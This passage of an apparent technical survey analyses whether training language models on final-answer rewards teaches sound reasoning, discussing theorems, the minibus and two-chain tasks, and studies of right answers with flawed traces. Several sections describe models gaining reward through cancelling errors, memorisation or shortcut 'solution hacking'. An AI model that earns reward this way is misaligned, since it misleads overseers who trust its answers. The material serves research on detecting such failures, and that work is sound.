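The share of sound reasoning grows throughout, as Wen and colleagues claim. But as b catches up with a, the signal fades, and the share levels off at 66%, the same as under a KL penalty.

The sound share can also rise and then fall. Suppose the model can't get rid of the slips in its sound reasoning, so a stays at 0.9, but it can learn which lucky guesses work on problems it sees many times. If each update multiplies the probability of an attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its average reward, the sound share climbs from 30% to 57%, when b also reaches 0.9 and sound traces lose their advantage. Accuracy then continues to rise from 90% towards 100% while the sound share falls towards zero.

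The results in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) seem more reassuring. The paper studies GRPO with a verifier that accepts some bad solutions and rejects some good ones. Let J be the probability that the verifier accepts a good solution minus the probability that it accepts a bad one. The average advantage of good solutions then exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad solutions die out, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, training favors neither kind, and if J is negative, bad solutions take over. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to write Python with noise added to the rewards, accuracy switched from rising to falling at J = 0, as predicted.

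If we treat an answer check as a noisy test of soundness, J is a − b. In the running example, J/σ is 0.7/0.49, or 1.42, which matches the distance from −0.43 to +1.00. The basic model of Rad and colleagues gives every bad solution the same chance of acceptance, so a policy can't learn which ones will pass. In that model, unsound reasoning disappears whenever a is greater than b. The 66% limit differs because an answer key makes the same mistakes every time. The two cancelling errors in the minibus problem always produce 37, so a policy can learn to repeat them. Rad and colleagues note that the acceptance rates may drift during training.

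Weak software tests are closer to an answer key in this respect, because they accept the same faulty program each time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with such tests on models from three families. The tests still separated good programs from bad on average, so the theory predicted that the share of false positives (faulty programs that pass) wouldn't grow. That prediction was correct, but the share fell in only one family. In the other two it stayed flat, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. The comparison with reasoning is indirect, because the experiment measured faulty programs, not faulty reasoning traces.

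When Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the share of right answers reached by sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 training steps, many right answers still rested on flawed reasoning, according to the language model they used as a judge. The share of sound reasoning wouldn't have risen at all if training could only adjust each attempt separately, so the model was probably also learning something that carried over between problems.

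Lucky solutions may carry over less well. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 30% of these problems showed no meaningful improvement, even though the model sometimes solved them and earned the reward. They still lagged behind when the researchers reused earlier right answers so that every batch had one right answer for every seven wrong ones, and when a separate test raised the group size to 64. The solutions with right answers often contained incoherent or wrong steps, and their updates had little in common with the updates from other problems.

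This suggests that rewards on many problems can strengthen the same sound method, while a lucky derivation is strengthened mostly by rewards on its own problem. That would help sound reasoning, but only on problems where the model already produces some. Chen, He and Zhao also mention that in longer training, the reward on some of the stuck problems rose sharply while accuracy on the validation problems dropped. This looks like memorisation, and resembles the case in which b overtakes a.

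### Reasoning as a series of choices

A model writes its reasoning one step at a time, and the same step can appear in both sound and unsound traces. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Daniel Barzilai, Yotam Wolf and Ronen Basri therefore ask which individual steps feedback on the final answer strengthens.

The paper treats reasoning as a choice of task at each of H steps. A task is a fixed operation, such as adding the next pair of digits, that produces the next token from the text so far. The model can already perform every task, and training changes only the probability that it picks each one at each step. That probability can depend on the position of the step but not on what the model wrote earlier. The model trains only on attempts with right answers, with no KL penalty.

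The central quantity is the task-advantage ratio. For task j at step h it is

$$\rho_{h,j}=\frac{\Pr(\text{right answer}\mid\text{task } j \text{ at step } h)}{\Pr(\text{right answer}\mid\text{some other task at step } h)}$$

Let p be the model's current probability of picking this task at this step, and p⁺ the task's share at this step among attempts with right answers. The model computes p from a score called a logit, where a higher logit gives a higher probability. The expected change in the logit from one update is exactly

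$$\Delta=c\;p^{+}\,(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{h,j}}\Big)$$

where c is a positive constant that includes the learning rate. If the task never leads to a right answer, ρ is zero and the change is −c·p.

The formula follows from the fact that training on right answers changes the logit in proportion to p⁺ − p, which is how much more common the task is among right attempts than among all attempts. By Bayes' rule, p⁺ is p times the success rate with the task, divided by the overall success rate. So p⁺ − p = p⁺(1 − r), where r is the overall success rate divided by the rate with the task. Because the overall rate is an average over attempts with and without the task, r = p + (1 − p)/ρ. Substituting this gives p⁺ − p = p⁺(1 − p)(1 − 1/ρ).

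The running example has only one step, a choice between a sound and an unsound method. The ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, p is 0.3 and p⁺ is 27/41, or about 0.66. Both p⁺ − p and the formula without c give 0.36. In this case, the ratio is above 1 exactly when a > b. With several steps, the ratio for one step also depends on what the model tends to do at all the other steps, so a correct step can have a ratio below 1 if the model usually makes mistakes after it.

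### Sound reasoning from flawed attempts

Barzilai and colleagues prove a positive result for problems where correct steps have a clear advantage. They assume that the correct task at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α and that every other task has a ratio below 1. This has to hold for every policy that picks each correct task at least as often as the base model does. With a suitable learning rate and batch size, the policy then reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε, with high probability, after a number of updates of order

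$$\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)\frac{H^2}{m^2}\,\log\frac{H}{m}$$

where m is the smaller of ε and the base model's lowest probability of picking a correct task. Doubling the length of the trace roughly quadruples the number of updates. The proof also shows that the model ends up writing the correct trace almost every time, so if the correct tasks are the sound steps, the guarantee covers soundness as well as accuracy.

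The margin α doesn't shrink with length if each error lowers the chance of success by a fixed factor. Suppose an attempt with one wrong step succeeds with probability λ, an attempt with two succeeds with probability λ², and so on. Then getting a step right instead of wrong multiplies the chance of success by the same ratio, 1/λ, however many other steps are wrong. The margin is therefore 1/λ − 1, whether the attempt has 20 steps or 2,000.

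The table applies this to 20 steps with two options each, for a base model that picks between them at random.

| Chance of surviving one error (λ) | Task-advantage ratio | Right answers before training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 315 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 156,000 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 in 1,048,576 |

When λ is 0.9, nearly all early rewards go to false positives, and only about one right answer in 376,000 comes from a trace with no errors. Training still leads to the correct trace, because each correct step appears in 52.6% of right attempts but only 50% of all attempts. The errors differ from one attempt to another, so the successful attempts share a slight excess of correct steps. A high rate of false positives early in training therefore doesn't show that answer feedback will fail to teach sound reasoning.

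The other rows show that the number of updates doesn't reflect how many attempts training takes, because the procedure keeps generating attempts until it has a full batch of right answers. When λ is zero, the ratio is the best possible, but the first right answer still takes about a million attempts, as in the tree with one correct path. In the proof, the number of updates and the batch size both grow like H², so the number of *right* attempts needed grows roughly like H⁴. The constants are also large. For 20 steps, α = 1, ε = 0.1 and a base model that picks correctly half the time, the proof's formula gives about 41 million updates. In simulations, the number of updates grew with the square of the length, as the theorem predicts.

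### Parity, where partial progress earns nothing

In the parity problem, the input is a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The model goes through the string and at each step either multiplies the next number into a running product or skips it. If it makes any wrong choices about which numbers to include, whether one or ten, its answer is right on exactly half of all inputs.

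A correct choice at one step therefore helps only if all the other d − 1 choices are correct too. For a base model that chooses at random, this has probability 1/2^{d−1}, and the success rates are

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{correct choice})=\frac12\Big(1+\frac1{2^{d-1}}\Big),\qquad \Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{wrong choice})=\frac12$$

The margin α is 1/2^{d−1}. For d = 20 it is 1/524,288, so a correct choice raises the success rate from 50% to about 50.0001%. Detecting a difference that small takes hundreds of billions of attempts. Half of all attempts earn the reward, unlike in the tree with one correct path, but the reward contains almost no information about which steps were correct.

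A better base model raises the ratio. If the model makes each of the other 19 choices correctly 90% of the time, the ratio is about 1.14, and at 99% it is about 1.83. Barzilai and colleagues think margins as small as those in random parity are unlikely in practice, because wrong steps usually make a right answer less likely.

Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, also find parity hard to learn from final answers. They consider how much the expected update depends on which of the 2^d possible hidden subsets is the target. For any fixed setting of the model's weights, the variance across targets is at most M/2^d, where M limits how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. For d = 20, that is less than a millionth of M, so the model gets nearly the same update whichever subset is the target. The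 variance is an average over all targets, so this result doesn't rule out learning by a base model that already leans towards the right one.

That paper's positive result for reinforcement learning uses step rewards, although its title could suggest that reinforcement learning solves such problems from answers alone. Lyu and colleagues study functions that depend on k of the d inputs, including parity, AND and OR. They break each function into operations on pairs. For k = 8, the model combines eight inputs into four results, then two, then one, so the trace has three levels. They compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given trace.

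| Training method | Earlier steps the model builds on | Feedback on each step | Updates for T levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with step rewards | Its own | Whether the step follows from the model's previous step | 1 |
| Supervised training with "teacher forcing" | The true ones | The true step | 1 |
| Supervised training without it | Its own | The true step | T |
| Reinforcement learning with answer reward | Its own | None until the end | Hard for parity |

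In supervised training without teacher forcing, the model has to learn the levels in order. If it gets the first level wrong, the true second level doesn't follow from what it wrote, so it can't learn much from that label. A step reward that accepts any step that follows from the previous one avoids this problem, because the model can learn to combine numbers correctly even when the numbers are wrong. If the step reward instead compares each step with the true trace, reinforcement learning can also become gradual. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised training should account for the kind of feedback each step gets.

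Learning everything in one update is possible only in a very simplified setting. The model is a single-layer transformer with a built-in mask that lets each level read only the level before it. The update uses the exact average gradient over all inputs, keeps only the sign of each component and takes a large step. The hardness result for final answers covers parity but not AND or OR.

### When two errors cancel

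Barzilai and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which the base model determines whether training on answers succeeds. Minibus arithmetic can serve as a similar example. In half the problems, as in the original, 5 seats are empty, so the answer is 42 − 5 = 37. In the other half, all the seats are full and 9 more people stand, so the answer is 42 + 9 = 51. At each step the model can work carefully or forget the ten it has to carry or borrow.

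If both steps are careful, the answer is always right, and if exactly one is careless, it is always wrong. If both are careless, the errors cancel on the first kind of problem and the answer is right, but on the second kind the model gets 31 instead of 51. So a model that is careless in both steps can be right half the time.

Let p be the probability of a careful step, the same at both steps. A careful multiplication leads to a right answer if the next step is careful too, which has probability p. A careless multiplication needs a careless next step and a problem where the errors cancel, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The task-advantage ratio of careful multiplication is

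$$\rho=\frac{p}{(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1-p}$$

This is greater than 1 exactly when p is greater than 1/3. By symmetry, the ratio for the second step is the same. If p starts above 1/3, both steps become more careful, which raises the ratio further, and accuracy approaches 100%. If p starts below 1/3, the reverse happens and accuracy approaches 50%. Barzilai and colleagues prove this for any learning rate, in the limit of very large batches.

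The overall accuracy, p² + (1 − p)²/2, is lowest at p = 1/3. Training raises accuracy from either side of this point, by increasing p if it starts above 1/3 and decreasing p if it starts below. In the second case, the model's reasoning gets worse while its training reward improves, and someone who watched only the accuracy would not see the difference.

This case also shows why the theorem of Wen and colleagues can't guarantee growth in sound reasoning. Take p = 0.2. In a hundred attempts, 4 are careful at both steps, and all 4 are right. Another 64 are careless at both steps, and half are right. The remaining 32 are careless at one step and are wrong. So a is 1 and b is 32/96, or one third, which easily satisfies a > b. Each sound trace gets an advantage of +1.33. But careful multiplication also appears in 16 attempts that are wrong because the second step is careless, and each gets −0.75.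 The total push on careful multiplication is 4 × 1.33 − 16 × 0.75, or about −6.7. Sound traces become rarer despite their positive average advantage, because the model can't strengthen a whole trace separately from the steps it shares with other traces.

A grader who marked each step would favour careful work at any value of p. Using problems on which the errors cancel less often would also help, because a weaker base model could then still learn the sound method. If the errors cancel on a fraction c of the problems, the threshold becomes c/(1 + c), which is about 9% when c is one tenth.

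A model that can read its own first line can escape the trap more easily. After a careful multiplication, only a careful second step leads to the right answer, so answer feedback would teach the model to be careful there. A careful start would then succeed every time and a careless start at most half the time, so the ratio for careful multiplication would rise above 1. But the model must still make careful starts often enough to learn from them, and below the threshold, training at first makes them rarer.

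### Measuring the advantage in a real model

We do not yet know whether real models meet the condition for learning sound steps, and Barzilai and colleagues leave the question for future work. In principle, we can estimate a task-advantage ratio the same way we estimate an advantage, by having the model finish many times from one version of a step and many times from the alternatives. But reliably distinguishing a 55% success rate from a 50% one takes about 1,600 continuations of each kind, and a long trace has many steps to test.

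Deciding what to compare is harder. A language model doesn't choose from a short list of tasks, so someone has to decide which of its sentences count as the same step. To find out whether sound steps have the advantage, someone also has to label steps as correct or incorrect, which answer feedback was supposed to make unnecessary. But labeling the steps in a sample of problems might be enough to check the condition, whereas process supervision needs labels throughout training.

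The condition on whole traces is easier to check. By Bayes' rule, a is greater than b exactly when sound traces are more common among right answers than among wrong ones (66% and 5% in the running example). An audit therefore has to include wrong answers, but Ding and colleagues reported flaws only among right ones. The condition probably holds on most mathematics problems, because a trace that really establishes its answer seldom ends in a wrong one. That makes it a weak test, which even the careless model with p = 0.2 passes.

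Some evidence suggests that correct steps have an advantage in practice. Liu and colleagues, for example, found successful continuations from correct beginnings, though their comparison favoured the continuations. Barzilai and colleagues point to findings that language models can often reach a right answer after a wrong step. That makes right answers common enough to learn from, but it also brings λ closer to 1, where the margin is small.

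A measurement also describes the model only when it is taken, but the convergence theorem requires the advantage to hold for every policy that training might pass through. In the minibus mixture, one measurement is enough to predict the outcome because a ratio that starts on one side of 1 stays there. A real model's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so its ratios can cross 1 in either direction, and researchers would have to repeat the measurement during training.

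## A proof that answer feedback can teach step-by-step reasoning, given easy examples

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, on one simple task, the correct step keeps its advantage during training when the model gets feedback only on its final answer. The proof requires that some of the training problems be easy.

### The two chains

The task has 2n numbered points, which form two separate chains of n points each. The prompt lists the links of both chains in any order and then gives a starting point. The model writes points one at a time until it writes the last point of either chain, which counts as its answer. The model scores 1 if its answer is the last point of the chain containing the starting point, and 0 otherwise.

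With n = 4, the chains might be 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4, with 7 as the starting point. Here are four possible attempts:

- 1, 5. Both steps go forward along the chain, and the attempt scores 1.
- 3, 7, 1, 5. The first step goes backward, but the attempt still scores 1.
- 2, 6, 4. The first step switches to the other chain, and the attempt scores 0.
- 5. The model jumps straight to the right end and scores 1.

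The numbers are assigned at random in each problem, so a model can't infer the answer from a point's number. A model that picks one of the two ends is right half the time.

### Why one step isn't enough

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of rounds of computation before it writes each token, and a long chain seems to need more. Ran-Milo and colleagues make this precise with two classes of circuits. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose number of gates grows only polynomially, and whose gates can each take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows only gates with a few inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The proof assumes that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture, and that the model stores each weight in a number of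 bits proportional to log n.

A transformer that answers in one step can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof then uses one of the hardest problems in NC¹, which is to multiply a long list of permutations of five objects and decide whether every object ends up where it started. Known results reduce this problem to deciding whether point t comes after point s on a single chain.

The last part of the proof turns that question into the two-chain task. It makes two copies of the single chain and crosses the outgoing links at t, so that each copy continues in the other. A path that starts at s in the first copy then ends in the second copy if t lies ahead, and in the first copy otherwise. A transformer that could always output the end point in one step could therefore solve the permutation problem, which would contradict the conjecture.

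The theorem shows that a one-step model can't be perfect at every chain length, but not that it does badly. The proof establishes that the model fails on at least one input, which lowers the best possible average reward by only 1/((2n)!·2(n − 1)), or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for n = 10. The same argument rules out any fixed number of written steps, so the trace has to get longer as the chains do.

The training theorems cover a model in which each new point depends only on the links and the point just written. The model has no other way to keep track of its position, so the trace is faithful by construction.

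### Direct and wandering solutions

A single layer is enough if the model can write intermediate points. The model can then carry out either the direct walk or the mostly backward walk, which earns nearly full reward because it almost never leaves its chain.

Suppose a model on a 10-point chain steps backward three times out of four, except at the first point, where it can only go forward. Starting from there, it needs about 29,500 steps on average to reach the end, while the direct route takes 9. Both routes earn the same reward, so any preference for the direct one has to come from the training process.

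### How the distance to the end affects learning

The training theorems start from a model that goes forward somewhat more often than backward but also has a substantial chance of switching chains. At first it treats all points other than its immediate neighbours nearly alike, so in a long chain most switches land far from where it was. The proof defines a long jump as a step that changes the distance to the end of a chain by two or more. From a starting point v, the chance of a right answer is

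$$S(v)=\big(1-h(v)\big)\,S_{\text{no jump}}(v)+\tfrac12\,h(v)$$

where h(v) is the chance of at least one long jump and S_no jump(v) is the chance of a right answer if there are none.

The one half comes from symmetry: a long jump is as likely to land at a given position on one chain as at the same position on the other. If the model jumps and then follows every link correctly, it reaches the right end half the time, so on average its correct steps after the jump get no credit.

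A simplified walk shows how this affects learning. Suppose the model makes a long jump 20% of the time and otherwise steps forward. From k steps away, it avoids jumping with probability 0.8^k, so its reward is ½ + ½·0.8^k. The last column of the table shows how much the reward would improve if the chance of a jump fell from 20% to 19%.

| Steps from the end | Attempts with no jump | Right answers | Improvement, in percentage points |
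|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 66% | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 50.6% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 50.0007% | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.00000002% | 50% | 0.000000025 |

When the model starts near the end of the chain, jumping less often noticeably increases its reward. From 100 steps away, it will almost certainly jump at some point whether its chance of jumping at each step is 20% or 19%, so a small improvement adds almost no reward. At distance 1, a forward first step is twice as likely as a jump to lead to a right answer, which gives a task-advantage ratio of 2. At distance 20, the ratio is only about 1.01. Half of these attempts succeed, so the problem differs from the one in the tree with one correct path, where successes are rare.

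Jumps are also why training discourages wandering. A backward step makes the attempt longer, which gives the model more chances to jump. In the simplified walk, moving back from distance 1 to distance 2 lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 82%. Moving back from distance 20 to 21 lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem requires some switching at the start because a model that never jumped would lose nothing by wandering.

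### With and without easy problems

Let c be the share of training problems that start within s steps of the end, where s is fixed and doesn't grow with n. All the other problems must start more than a·n steps from the end, for some fraction a between 0 and 1. With n = 100, for instance, 10% of the problems might start within 3 steps of the end and the rest more than 50 steps away. Theorem 2 of the paper then states that after a training time of at most order

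$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point, from any starting point. Training time here is the time variable of an idealised, continuous version of gradient training, and it corresponds to a polynomial number of ordinary updates. Halving the share of easy problems doubles the bound.

The guarantee applies to each step separately, and a long trace has many steps. With ε = 0.01, a model that starts 99 steps from the end takes every step forward only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires reducing ε to about 0.0005, which multiplies the bound on training time by about 370. The bound is still polynomial in n.

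The proof writes the effect of reward training on the model as a sum over the steps of an attempt. For example, a forward step's contribution to avoiding jumps is its probability times how much it lowers the chance of a later jump. On easy problems, training makes the model more likely to take forward steps and less likely to take backward steps or jumps. Hard problems have almost no effect either way.

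The model also applies what it learns near the end to points far from it. Because it treats all points alike, training changes only three numbers, which control every step: the scores for going forward, going backward and going anywhere else. A model that stops jumping near the end therefore stops jumping everywhere. This makes it like a model that must use a single method for all problems, a case in which answer feedback favoured the more reliable method.

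Theorem 3 covers training without easy problems. If every training problem starts more than a·n steps from the end, then for any training time below

$$\varepsilon^2\,e^{\kappa n}$$

the model's distribution over attempts stays within ε of where it began. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of attempts. The constant κ is positive and doesn't depend on n. If it were 0.1, adding 100 points to each chain would multiply the time by about 22,000. The theorem assumes exact average gradients, so the failure isn't due to sampling noise, which would make matters worse in practice.

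*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a related theorem about training in stages of increasing difficulty. In one version, the learner starts with shortened traces, which get longer at each stage. In another, it is given the correct beginning of a trace, and gradually less of it as training proceeds. Both reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the depth of the reasoning. Ran-Milo and colleagues object that such stages in effect provide feedback on partial progress. Their own result requires only a mixture of problems, without stages, and every reward depends on the final answer to the full problem.

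### The assumptions, and which ones matter

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained small transformers on the chain task itself and dropped most of the assumptions behind the proof.

| Assumption in the proof | What the experiments did |
|---|---|
| The model has one layer with linear attention | Kept this |
| The model can write only points and can't write the same point twice in a row | Dropped the restriction |
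| It starts with a preference for forward over backward steps and a real chance of switching chains | Started from tiny random weights |
| It starts by treating all points alike | Started from tiny random weights |
| Training uses exact average gradients in continuous time | Used sampled attempts and ordinary updates |
| Training changes only the attention weights, while fixed value weights already encode which points each link joins | Trained both |
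| No training problem has an intermediate distance | Included every distance in the main test |

With chains of 4, 8 and 12 points, the models answered 100%, 100% and 99.3% of test problems correctly, and they walked directly to the end on 100%, 99.3% and 94.2%. So on the longest chains, the models reached the right answer by some other route on about 5% of problems.

In another test with 12-point chains, every training problem started within 4 steps of the end. The model then solved all the test problems by the direct route, including those that started 11 steps away. It did better than the model trained on every distance.

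### Tests on language models

For a more realistic test, Ran-Milo and colleagues used puzzles made of equations. Each puzzle has 15 variables that can be 0 or 1, a shuffled list of equations such as "x₃ = x₄ + 1, modulo 2", at least one known value, and a question about one variable. A variable can depend on two others, so the puzzles branch. A puzzle's difficulty is the length of the longest path of dependencies from a known value to the variable in question. The hardest puzzles have a path of 14 links, and the mixed training set draws evenly on lengths from 1 to 14.

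They trained two models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GRPO with 8 attempts per puzzle. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format. A second experiment used arithmetic word problems of up to 20 operations and a model with 100 million parameters that had already learned from worked solutions with up to 10 operations. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems.

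| Model | Trained on the hardest problems only | Trained on a mixture that includes them | Trained on an easier mixture without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Small model with worked solutions | 43.15% | 84.77% | 78.68% |

The answers to the equation puzzles are 0 or 1, so 52.9% and 50.2% are about what guessing would give. Only about one puzzle in 14 in the mixture was as hard as the test, yet models trained on the mixture did far better on hard puzzles than models trained only on hard ones. The training curves had levelled off, so more training on the hard set probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

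The last row isn't comparable with the others, because a problem counts as solved there if at least one of the small model's 128 attempts has the right answer. By this lenient measure, the model solved 85 of 197 test problems after training on hard ones only and 167 after training on the mixture. The "easy" problems had at least 10 operations, the most the model had seen in worked solutions, so a problem can be easy for a particular model without being short.

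A mixture is also more varied than a set of equally hard problems, and variety alone might help, so the researchers compared mixtures with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. On the equation puzzles, Qwen reached 96.8% with levels 5, 10 and 15 but only 52.9% with levels 13, 14 and 15. The small model solved 80.2% with levels 10, 13, 17 and 20, and 48.2% with levels 17 to 20.

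Very easy problems alone weren't enough for these models, although Theorem 2 allows every training problem to be easy. This may be because the model in the theorem has only three adjustable numbers and can't learn a method that works only near the end of a chain. A language model can learn a method that solves two-step puzzles and fails on longer ones, so it also needs problems that expose the failure.

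### How the reasoning was judged

To see which procedure Qwen had learned, the researchers gave it puzzles in which the relevant variables form a single chain. An efficient solver traces the chain back from the target to a known value, then computes forward. GPT-5.1 classified 98 of 100 solutions with right answers as following this procedure.

GPT-5.1's instructions were to judge the procedure and ignore whether the steps were correct, so the 98% doesn't measure soundness. Because the arithmetic uses only 0 and 1, wrong steps can easily lead to a right answer. On a single chain, one slip flips every later value, and a second slip restores the values after it. But high accuracy makes this unlikely. If slips occur independently over 14 steps and 96.2% of answers are right, fewer than one attempt in a thousand should contain slips that cancel. The paper also prints one full solution from each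 language model to a branching puzzle, and every line of arithmetic in both is correct.

The count also can't show how much of the preference came from training without the same count for the model before training. Qwen's printed solution starts from the known value and looks backward only when it needs a missing variable, a looser procedure than the one the judge had to look for.

### Valid procedures and invalid shortcuts

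A backward step follows a real link, so a wandering trace can be long and still contain nothing false. An attempt that reaches the right end after a jump, which follows no link, is a false positive. Training removes both faults, but jumps are the easier kind of unsound reasoning to remove. They lead to the right answer only half the time, so a model that keeps making them can't get close to full reward. Direct and wandering solutions can both get close to full reward, and the theorem's main contribution is about which of these two valid procedures the model learns.

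In this task, no invalid procedure almost always gives the right answer. Suppose every prompt listed the link to the correct end point last, and the model had information about the order of the links. The model could then copy the answer from the prompt and earn full reward at any distance, and the proof would give no reason to expect it to learn to follow the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues exclude this case because their model has no information about the order of its input.

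Easy problems help in this task because they require the same method as hard ones, with fewer steps. Other easy problems could do harm. For example, a careless solver gets some problems in the minibus mixture right because two errors cancel.

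## Measurements of reasoning in models trained on answers

Errors that cancel also occur in the work of real models. Wen and colleagues print one such case, a solution by the base model Qwen2.5-32B to a problem from the 2024 AIME. Each corner of a regular octagon is red or blue at random, and the solver must find the chance that some rotation takes every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. This is possible for 115 of the 256 colourings. The model also arrives at 115, but three of its five counts are wrong:

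| Blue corners | Model's count | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 | −16 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 | +24 |
| Total | 115 | 115 | 0 |

The contest is older than the model, so the total may come from memory rather than luck. An answer check accepts the solution either way. Many studies count such solutions in trained models, but few also count them before training, which is needed to tell whether training on answers makes them rarer.

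### How many right answers have unsound traces

In *Right Is Not Enough*, mathematics graduate students with competition experience read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The solutions covered 146 olympiad-level problems with a definite final answer. The answers were right 80.1% of the time, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound, so about half of the right answers lacked sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers and no sound solutions. The answer to an olympiad problem is often easy to guess from a few small cases but hard to prove. In the full data set, which also includes proofs, 34.1% of the flawed solutions relied on guessing and 59.8% contained logical fallacies.

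Newer models did better on a different test. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, two language models debated the labels for all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The lead author's ruling decided the label for 16 of the 24. These models have probably had several kinds of training, so outcome reward alone may not explain their errors.

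A program can replace the human reader if the problems are simple enough. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that records which quantities each step needs. Their checker parses the trace, then requires that every name in it has an earlier definition, each step uses exactly the right quantities, the arithmetic is correct, and the trace ends with the requested quantity.

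The models in this study have only 124 million parameters and learned by imitating valid traces, with no reinforcement learning. The results therefore show that models can give right answers with invalid traces, but not how outcome reward affects this. The training problems had up to 15 operations. Among right answers, 0.5% had invalid traces at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

The counts in these three studies are enough to calculate s (the share of sound traces), a (the chance of a right answer given a sound trace) and b (the chance of a right answer given an unsound trace).

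| Study | s | a | b | Right answers with unsound traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Right Is Not Enough*, olympiad problems | 40% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, physics | 55% | 100% | 22% | 16% |
| Puduppully and colleagues, 15 operations | 99% | 99.5% | 41% | 0.5% |
| Same models, 20 operations | 80% | 96% | 32% | 7.5% |
| Same models, 23 operations | 42% | 94% | 32% | 31.6% |

In every row a is larger than b, the condition for sound traces to have a positive average advantage in GRPO. But the theorem applies to one problem at a time, and these figures pool many problems. Easy problems, where sound traces and right answers are both common, could make a exceed b overall even if a were smaller than b on some hard problems.

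Between 20 and 23 operations, b hardly changes. False positives become more common because valid traces become rarer, which leaves more invalid traces that could reach the right answer by chance. Ding and colleagues likewise found that flawed solutions were most common on problems the model rarely solved. A high rate of false positives may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems more than the training method.

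Wrong steps are also more likely to lead to the right answer by chance in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, because iGSM keeps only the remainder of each result after division by 23. On problems with 23 operations, 377 of the 750 invalid traces with right answers had a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the mistake happened to give the right value, and in 119, a later multiplication by zero removed its effect. None of the 377 contained a calculation error, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted them all.

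The grading standards also differ. The olympiad annotators rejected any solution with a logical gap or an unjustified conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims as errors, so a plausible claim without proof passed. This probably explains some of the difference between 50% and 16%.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead measures "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer by a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning the problem is meant to test. The share of right answers that were hacks ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across frontier models, and was 21% for GPT-5.5. The rate was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

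In one example from Ren and colleagues, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes must lie near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers, and found six primes with the right product. They call this a hack because it replaces the expected number theory with a search. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding the six primes proves the answer. The trace is therefore sound, which shows that some hacks are not false positives.

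A model can avoid some of these shortcuts if its instructions discourage them and allow it to give no answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strongest of these instructions lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, but the share of answers that were right and free of shortcuts fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. The model declined to answer 27.3% of the problems.

### What judges miss

Outside iGSM, all these counts depend on someone's judgement. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

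Large studies usually rely on language models as judges. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight such judges on physics solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a judge flags and the share of clean solutions it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. Giving the judges the correct final answer raised their average score from 0.637 to 0.796.

The improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the judges flagged 30 percentage points more of the flawed traces, so it may not reflect better checking of the reasoning. For solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, the false positives that an answer check already misses, the share the judges caught fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

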